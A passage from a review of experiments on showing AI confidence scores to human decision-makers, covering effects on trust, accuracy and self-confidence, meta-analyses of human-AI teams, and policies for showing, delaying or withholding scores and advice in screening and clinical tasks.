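In an experiment on labelling text, Desmond and colleagues had 54 participants sort customers' questions into 21 categories. Two thirds of the participants had help from a model that listed its five most probable categories, with a bar showing the probability of each. Participants with help were faster and more accurate. But the comparison group saw all 21 categories in alphabetical order, so the shorter list could explain the improvement even without the bars.

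### Diagnosing breast tumours and approving loans

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* is the closest of the 2025 experiments to a detection task. In it, 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images alone, then ten with the system's diagnosis, then ten with both its diagnosis and its probabilities. In two further sets of ten, the system also marked the suspected tumour. The researchers counted a probability of at least 90% as high confidence and anything lower as low, and compared both with the images shown with a diagnosis but no probability.

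According to the abstract, high confidence substantially increased trust, but the increase was only about 0.1 points on a five-point scale and was not significant (p = 0.17). Low confidence significantly reduced trust, by about 0.16 points. The scores therefore seem to have made clinicians more cautious when confidence was low, without making them noticeably more trusting when it was high.

High confidence may have reduced accuracy much more than the article reports, because two estimates in its results table may have been swapped. The table gives a drop of 1.5 percentage points for high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675). These figures imply standard errors that differ about thirtyfold, whereas the two standard errors are nearly equal for trust, agreement and time. Swapping the two estimates would make them nearly equal for accuracy too. High confidence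 would then have reduced accuracy by 8.7 points, from about 74% to 65%.

If that is what happened, the system was probably overconfident. If its scores had been calibrated, it would have been right on at least 90% of the high-confidence images. Clinicians agreed with it at least as often on those images as on the others, so their accuracy should have risen instead of falling. There are other possible explanations, though, because everyone saw the images without probabilities before those with them. Fatigue or more difficult images could have lowered accuracy in the later stages.

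The loan experiment is a clearer example of misleading scores. Its 288 participants each judged eight applications, and everyone who had the model's help saw its prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy of 83%. The researchers deliberately included many wrong predictions. The model was right on only two of the four high-confidence applications but on three of the four low-confidence ones. Someone who followed the high-confidence predictions and went against the rest would have been right on three of the eight applications, compared with five for someone who followed every prediction.

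Participants nevertheless relied on the scores. The odds that they agreed with the model were about 3.4 times as high on the high-confidence applications, and they rated those decisions as easier. They were also more accurate on those applications, even though the model was not. One possible reason is that low scores led participants to reject advice that was usually right. But there were only four applications at each confidence level, so the high-confidence ones may have been easier for people.

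Like Spain's experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* has no condition in which people saw the aid's advice without a confidence score. Also, approving a loan involves a prediction about an applicant, and the user can't find what the model missed by looking at the evidence again, as a screener sometimes can.

### Effects on users' own confidence

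To combine a score with her own judgement, a user needs to know how sure she should be of that judgement. Li and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's confidence changes people's confidence in themselves. Their 270 participants predicted incomes in 40 cases alone, then 40 with a model, then 40 more alone. The model's confidence averaged 80.4%, close to its accuracy of 80%.

In the second stage, participants' average self-confidence moved closer to the model's average, and it was still closer than at the start in the third stage, after the model was removed. The shifts were small to moderate, at 0.42 and 0.30 standard deviations. Among the half of participants who learned after each case whether they had been right, the effect in the third stage was no longer significant. The effect did not depend on whether the model advised the participant, had equal weight in the decision or made the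 decision itself.

Participants stated their self-confidence before seeing the model's score on each case, so the shift reflects a change in how sure they felt in general, not a response to that score. Their accuracy did not change, so for most of them the extra confidence was unjustified. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the model, and moving closer to the model's confidence made their calibration worse.

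Suppose a user is right 64% of the time but has come to feel 80% sure. If the model gives a different answer with a well-calibrated confidence of 75%, she will keep her own answer because her confidence is higher, even though the model is more likely to be right. Li and colleagues' results fit this example.

Among participants who received the model's advice, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence more often rejected correct advice (a correlation of 0.34) and made less accurate final decisions (−0.22). These are only correlations, and people with poor self-knowledge might have used the advice badly whatever they saw.

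Every participant saw the model's confidence, so the study also can't separate the effect of the score from that of practice or of working with a model at all. The researchers point out that a general boost from having help would not explain why very confident participants became less confident while others became more so. Some of this change could be regression to the mean, since people with unusually high or low ratings in one stage tend to give less extreme ones in the next. A group that completed all three stages without seeing any scores would show whether the scores caused the changes.

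If the effect also occurs in detection tasks, it complicates the idea that scores help "when the person is uncertain", because a display used for some weeks may have changed how uncertain its users feel without making the images easier or harder for them.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

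Experiments that displayed the system's confidence did not have significantly different results from those that didn't, on either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to focus less on confidence displays and explanations, and more on how work is divided between the person and the AI and how well each performs alone.

The result gives reason to doubt that displaying confidence has a large general benefit, but it can't show that the display makes no difference. The analysis compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, users and systems. It averages over all the cases in each experiment, so harm on easy cases could cancel out a benefit on difficult ones. The researchers expect that some of the factors they examined interact, but they had too few studies to detect these interactions.

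Relative ability mattered much more. Where people alone were better than the AI system, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone (g = −0.54), though it still did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.74). One group of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

| Percentage correct | People alone | AI alone | Together |
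|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. This counts against a simple version of the common reading, in which aids do harm wherever people already do well. However, people can outperform the system without finding the task easy. Those who classify 81% of birds correctly still make many errors that an aid could help them avoid, unlike screeners who judge nearly every uncluttered bag correctly.

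In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. They used AI agents to find, select and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, and they discuss no result for displayed confidence.

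The earlier finding on confidence may not be final, because the finding on explanations changed between the 2024 and 2026 analyses. In the first, explaining the system's answers made no significant difference to how much people gained from it. In the second, people gained significantly more when the system gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The change may reflect the newer experiments' use of different systems and often different tasks. It could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

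## When to show a score and when to withhold it

If confidence scores help people on some images and harm them on others, an aid could show the scores only where they help. The gain would depend on the size of the benefit and the harm, how common difficult images are, and how well the system can predict which images a person will find difficult.

### The value of showing a score

The numbers in this example are assumed, not experimental results. A screener judges 1,000 images, 800 easy for her and 200 difficult. Seeing the aid's score along with its verdict, rather than the verdict alone, lowers her accuracy by 1 percentage point on the easy images and raises it by 5 points on the difficult ones. Showing the score on every image therefore causes 8 errors and prevents 10, a net gain of 2 correct answers, whereas showing it only on the difficult images would gain 10.

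The loss and the gain cancel out when

share of difficult images = loss / (loss + gain) = 1 / (1 + 5)

or about 17%. If fewer images than that are difficult, never showing the score is better than always showing it.

If a missed target is ten times as bad as a false alarm, whether to show the score depends on how many of the errors it causes and prevents are misses and how many are false alarms. The table gives two assumed breakdowns of the same 8 extra and 10 prevented errors, with each false alarm weighted 1 and each miss weighted 10.

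| | Breakdown A | Breakdown B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors on easy images | 8 false alarms | 3 misses, 5 false alarms |
| Errors prevented on difficult images | 4 misses, 6 false alarms | 1 miss, 9 false alarms |
| Cost added on easy images | 8 | 35 |
| Cost saved on difficult images | 46 | 19 |
| Net effect of always showing the score | Saves 38 | Costs 16 |
| Break-even share of difficult images | 4% | 32% |

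Accuracy is the same in both columns, but if an airport must either always show the score or never show it, the option it should choose differs between them. The airport can't determine which case applies from an experiment that reports only accuracy.

The break-even share also applies to single images. If all errors are equally serious, the system should show the score whenever the chance that the image is difficult for the user is above 17%. If it correctly flags 75% of the difficult images but also flags 20% of the easy ones, it shows the score on 150 difficult and 160 easy images, for a net gain of about 6 correct answers. Only 7% of the remaining images are difficult, which is below the 17% threshold, so the system should hide the score on them. With a much worse estimate of difficulty, that figure could exceed 17%, and always showing the score would be better.

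These calculations assume that a user who sees no score on an image decides as she would if the aid never showed scores. Some of the experiments below contradict that assumption.

### The main policies

| Policy | Steps | What the designer must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show | The score appears with every image | Whether the scores are calibrated | It harms decisions on easy images, or users stop paying attention |
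| Use a threshold | The score appears only if it is above, or below, a cut-off | Where the cut-off should be, and how users interpret a missing score | Users take a missing score to mean that there is no target |
| Show on request | The user presses a button to see the score | Whether users know when they need help | Users who are confident but wrong don't ask |
| Show after a first answer | The user answers, sees the score and can change the answer | Whether there is time for a second decision | Users stick to a wrong answer |
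| Show when the person is likely to be wrong | The system compares the person's and the aid's chances of being right | The person's chance of error on this image | The estimate is wrong |

Most experiments on these policies withheld or delayed the aid's whole answer, not just its score, so they are only indirect evidence about scores.

### Showing every score or using a threshold

Always showing the score requires no estimate of difficulty. In the mammography study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists using AI could see a score for the whole examination and one for each suspicious finding. But always showing a score may not improve accuracy on average. In an income-prediction experiment in *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023), people who always saw an AI system's recommendation and its calibrated confidence were right 72.0% of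 the time, compared with 72.1% for people working alone.

People may also give less weight to advice they get every time. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had online workers predict whether defendants released before trial would break the terms of their release. When an algorithm's estimate differed from their own, people who saw it on every case adopted that exact estimate 31% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw it on randomly chosen cases. Within the second group, those who happened to receive less advice tended to follow it more (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, but say that other differences between the groups could also explain the gap.

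*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a study of German breast-cancer screening in which the software used two thresholds, giving a prediction only when it was confident that a mammogram was normal or confident that it was suspicious. According to the review *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, 260,739 of the 463,094 women had AI-supported readings. These readings found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, about one more per 1,000 than readings without AI (a 17.6% increase), and led to fewer recalls. It is unclear from this comparison whether withholding the uncertain predictions contributed to the higher detection rate.

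*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a similar policy using decisions that radiologists had already made without AI. The simulation assumes that radiologists would make the same decisions with software that sometimes withheld its judgement.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. A model gave separate scores from 0 to 100 for three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with the model. One group saw all the scores. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The table gives the results for the predictions withheld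 from the second group.

| | Clinicians alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding these predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. If a miss again counts ten times as much as an unneeded treatment, the weighted error total for 100 patients who need a treatment and 100 who don't is 350 for clinicians alone, 465 with the predictions shown and 461 with them withheld. Withholding them is therefore barely better than showing them. Clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it didn't mean this. A screener could similarly assume that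 a bag with no box contains no threat.

The policy in this experiment was also better than any real threshold, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide. On the other hand, clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so fatigue may explain part of the difference between their aided and unaided results. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 among those who had. Experience with these tools may help, although the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

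Withholding may work better when each image needs only one decision. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, by Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), people checked wildlife-camera photographs for animals. Jabbour and colleagues report that withholding reduced the harm from wrong predictions in that task. They suggest that the clinicians in their own study may have favoured the conditions whose scores were still shown, which couldn't happen with only one decision per photograph.

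An aid can instead offer information only when its confidence is low. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI system's two most likely answers to 191 items on which its confidence was below a threshold. These hints helped when they drew attention to relevant material that people could check. They failed when checking took more effort than answering without help, or when they introduced a tempting wrong answer.

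### Advice on request or after a first answer

A delay gives people time to form their own view before they see the AI system's. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient they thought had the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its advice appeared immediately in two conditions. In three others, participants had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds or answer first. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient.

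| | No AI | Immediate advice | Click, wait or answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Having to click, wait or answer first made people less likely to follow wrong advice (48% versus 64% with immediate advice), but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Judging by the averages, when the advice was right, people identified the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with the other designs. Those designs apparently made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which works best.

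Participants who liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the advice was wrong. A designer who asks users which display they prefer could therefore choose the one that misleads them most.

Letting people choose when to see advice may not change how it affects them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer, but did so much less often with access to AI advice. The results were largely the same whether people had to request the advice or, in a further study with 853 participants, saw it automatically. Users also have to notice that they need help before they request it, and a screener who is sure that a bag is clear has no reason to ask.

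*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret digital mammograms before they see the marks from computer-aided detection software. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites experiments suggesting that over-reliance on marks does more harm when the marks appear with the image than when they appear after a first decision. This fits the earlier account of cues, because a mark can't cut short a search that is already finished.

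Answering first takes extra time, and people may defend their first answer. In Li and colleagues' study, participants who received advice after answering still switched to the AI system's answer in about 62% of initial disagreements. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* analysed 206 trials in which a person's first answer differed from the AI system's. The odds of adopting the system's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of the person's confidence on a five-point scale. Delayed advice may therefore do little to correct people who are confident but wrong.

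### Advice only when the person is likely to be wrong

Noti and Chen trained a model on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people to recognise when the algorithm's risk estimate would be more accurate than the person's. They then divided 1,096 participants among five conditions. In one condition, 218 participants each made a prediction, and the model used that prediction and the facts of the case to decide whether to show the estimate. The model chose correctly 74% of the time, whereas always showing the estimate would have been correct in only 42% of cases.

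People advised in this way made more accurate predictions than people who always saw the estimate. Their average score was 0.622 compared with 0.578 when measured as 1 minus the error, and 0.781 compared with 0.770 when measured as 1 minus the squared error. A policy that always chose the better prediction raised the scores to 0.653 and 0.825. The trained model achieved about three fifths of that possible improvement on the first measure and a fifth on the second.

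The improvement came with more misses. The next table applies the published error rates to 1,000 defendants, 326 of whom break the terms of their release, the same share as in Noti and Chen's data. A prediction above 30% counts as a "yes".

| | No advice | Advice on every case | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 118 | 136 | 168 |
| False alarms | 355 | 256 | 154 |
| All errors | 473 | 392 | 322 |
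| Cost if a miss is ten times as bad | 1,535 | 1,616 | 1,834 |

Selective advice leads to the fewest errors, but to the most harm if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A court that gave misses that much weight would use a cut-off below 30%, which could change how the display policies rank. For a screening task, though, the result is a reason to train the display policy on how harmful each type of error is, as well as on accuracy.

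Ma and colleagues estimated each person's chance of being right more directly. Participants first predicted 20 people's incomes without help. The system turned their answers into simple rules, which they could correct. For each new case, it found the ten most similar cases with known answers and applied the person's rules to them. The estimate is the average over those ten cases of

w × (1 if the rules give the right answer, 0 if not) + (1 − w) × 0.5

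where w = 2/(2 + d) and d measures how different the old case is from the new one. At a distance of 2, w is 0.5, so a right answer counts as 0.75 and a wrong one as 0.25. Less similar cases count as values closer to 0.5, which is the chance of guessing correctly.

In a preliminary test with 30 people, Ma and colleagues looked at cases in which either the person or the AI system was right, but not both. Their method identified the right one 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a simple rule of trusting the system whenever its confidence was above 70%.

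The main experiment, with 289 valid participants, compared three ways of using the estimate. The first display showed the person's and the system's chances of being right side by side. The second asked people to answer first if they were more likely than the system to be right, and otherwise showed the recommendation immediately. The third hid the recommendation when the person was more likely to be right, but still showed an explanation. Accuracy was 75.8%, 76.7% and 75.4%, respectively, compared with 72.0% for people who saw only the system's recommendation and confidence. The improvement was statistically significant for the second display (p = 0.027) and narrowly missed significance for the other two (p = 0.078 for both). When the system was right but unsure, people did worse with the third display than with the ordinary confidence display.

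Withholding advice on some decisions may also change how people respond to later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment on personal finance. Some participants received advice on every decision, while others received none on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone then received advice on two final decisions. Among participants who considered themselves financially skilled, those who had experienced withheld advice accepted the final advice more often (53.3% versus 38.2%). Among the other participants, those who had experienced withheld advice accepted it slightly less often (68.1% versus 73.4%), though this drop was not significant by itself.

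Pointless contradictions, rather than constant advice, may explain part of this difference. On two earlier decisions, the system recommended a different good option to control group participants who had already chosen a good one, which may have made those who thought they knew the subject less receptive. The advice was never wrong, so the experiment also doesn't show whether selective advice makes people better at rejecting mistakes.

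Proposed systems take more of the user's behaviour into account. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes a method that uses a person's past decisions and tolerance for contradictory advice, and *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) also considers the drawbacks of giving advice. Advice has little value if the user will probably reject it, even when she is wrong. *When not to help* (2025) models when to withhold advice as difficulty varies, but assumes that the advice is always right, so it leaves out the harm that wrong advice can do on easy images.

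### Estimating difficulty before choosing the display

Maltz and Shinar's advice to reserve cues for difficult tasks is practical if the whole task is difficult. If difficulty varies from bag to bag, the system has to estimate each bag's difficulty before choosing what to show.

Past performance is the best-tested basis for an estimate. A designer can have many people judge a set of images alone, then train a model to predict which kinds of image they get wrong. The model then estimates how hard an image is for an average person, as with Noti and Chen's training data. An estimate for one person requires many more decisions from that person. After 20 similar cases, the margin of error for someone who is right 70% of the time is about 20 percentage points. The right answers must also be known, and an airport rarely learns about the weapons its screeners miss, so a record based only on the weapons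 they found would overstate their accuracy. The estimates also need updating, because people learn. Noti and Chen's participants matched or beat the algorithm more often as the experiment went on, and the trained model showed less advice as a result.

Response time is easier to record, and it can increase with difficulty. See and colleagues' observers took longer to find missile launchers in scrub than on open ground. But a slow response may only mean that there was a lot to search, and because people take longer to rule out a target than to find one, slow responses would often be to harmless bags. Someone who stops searching too early responds quickly and misses the target, so a display that offers help after ten seconds would not help her. None of the experiments on selective advice described here used response time to decide what to show, and Wolczynski and colleagues used it only as a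 statistical control.

Asking people how sure they are takes little time, but their answers may not be informative. Ma and colleagues found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy in a small study of their task, although earlier experiments found a moderate one. The system must also ask before it shows its own score, because seeing the score can change the answer. Even with that order, the same rating could mean something different after weeks of use, because Li and colleagues found that people's self-confidence drifts towards an AI system's average. Withholding advice may also make cases feel harder, since clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study rated cases as slightly more difficult when the model withheld predictions than when they worked alone.

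### Published guidance

Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, advise that AI systems tell users when a recommendation is uncertain, and expect this to reduce over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues came close to testing this in one of their two conditions with immediate advice, which showed the system's confidence as a percentage only when the system was uncertain. Participants in that condition did not perform significantly differently from those who saw the same advice and explanation without a percentage. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, people who always saw the system's confidence agreed with its wrong recommendations more often than people in two of the three adaptive designs.

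Zhao and Xu also recommend adapting systems to individual users, but warn that adaptive systems can seem inconsistent. The experiments give some support to both points. Ma and colleagues' participants did better when the order of the steps depended on their estimated ability. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians, however, missed more treatments when the model withheld some of its scores than when they worked alone.

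A more specific rule is that radiologists must read a mammogram before seeing the software's marks, and the experiments on the timing of marks support it. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* adds that radiologists must not disregard a suspicious area just because the software hasn't marked it. That instruction may not be enough, since readers in the mammography experiments described earlier found fewer of the unmarked cancers when they used the software.
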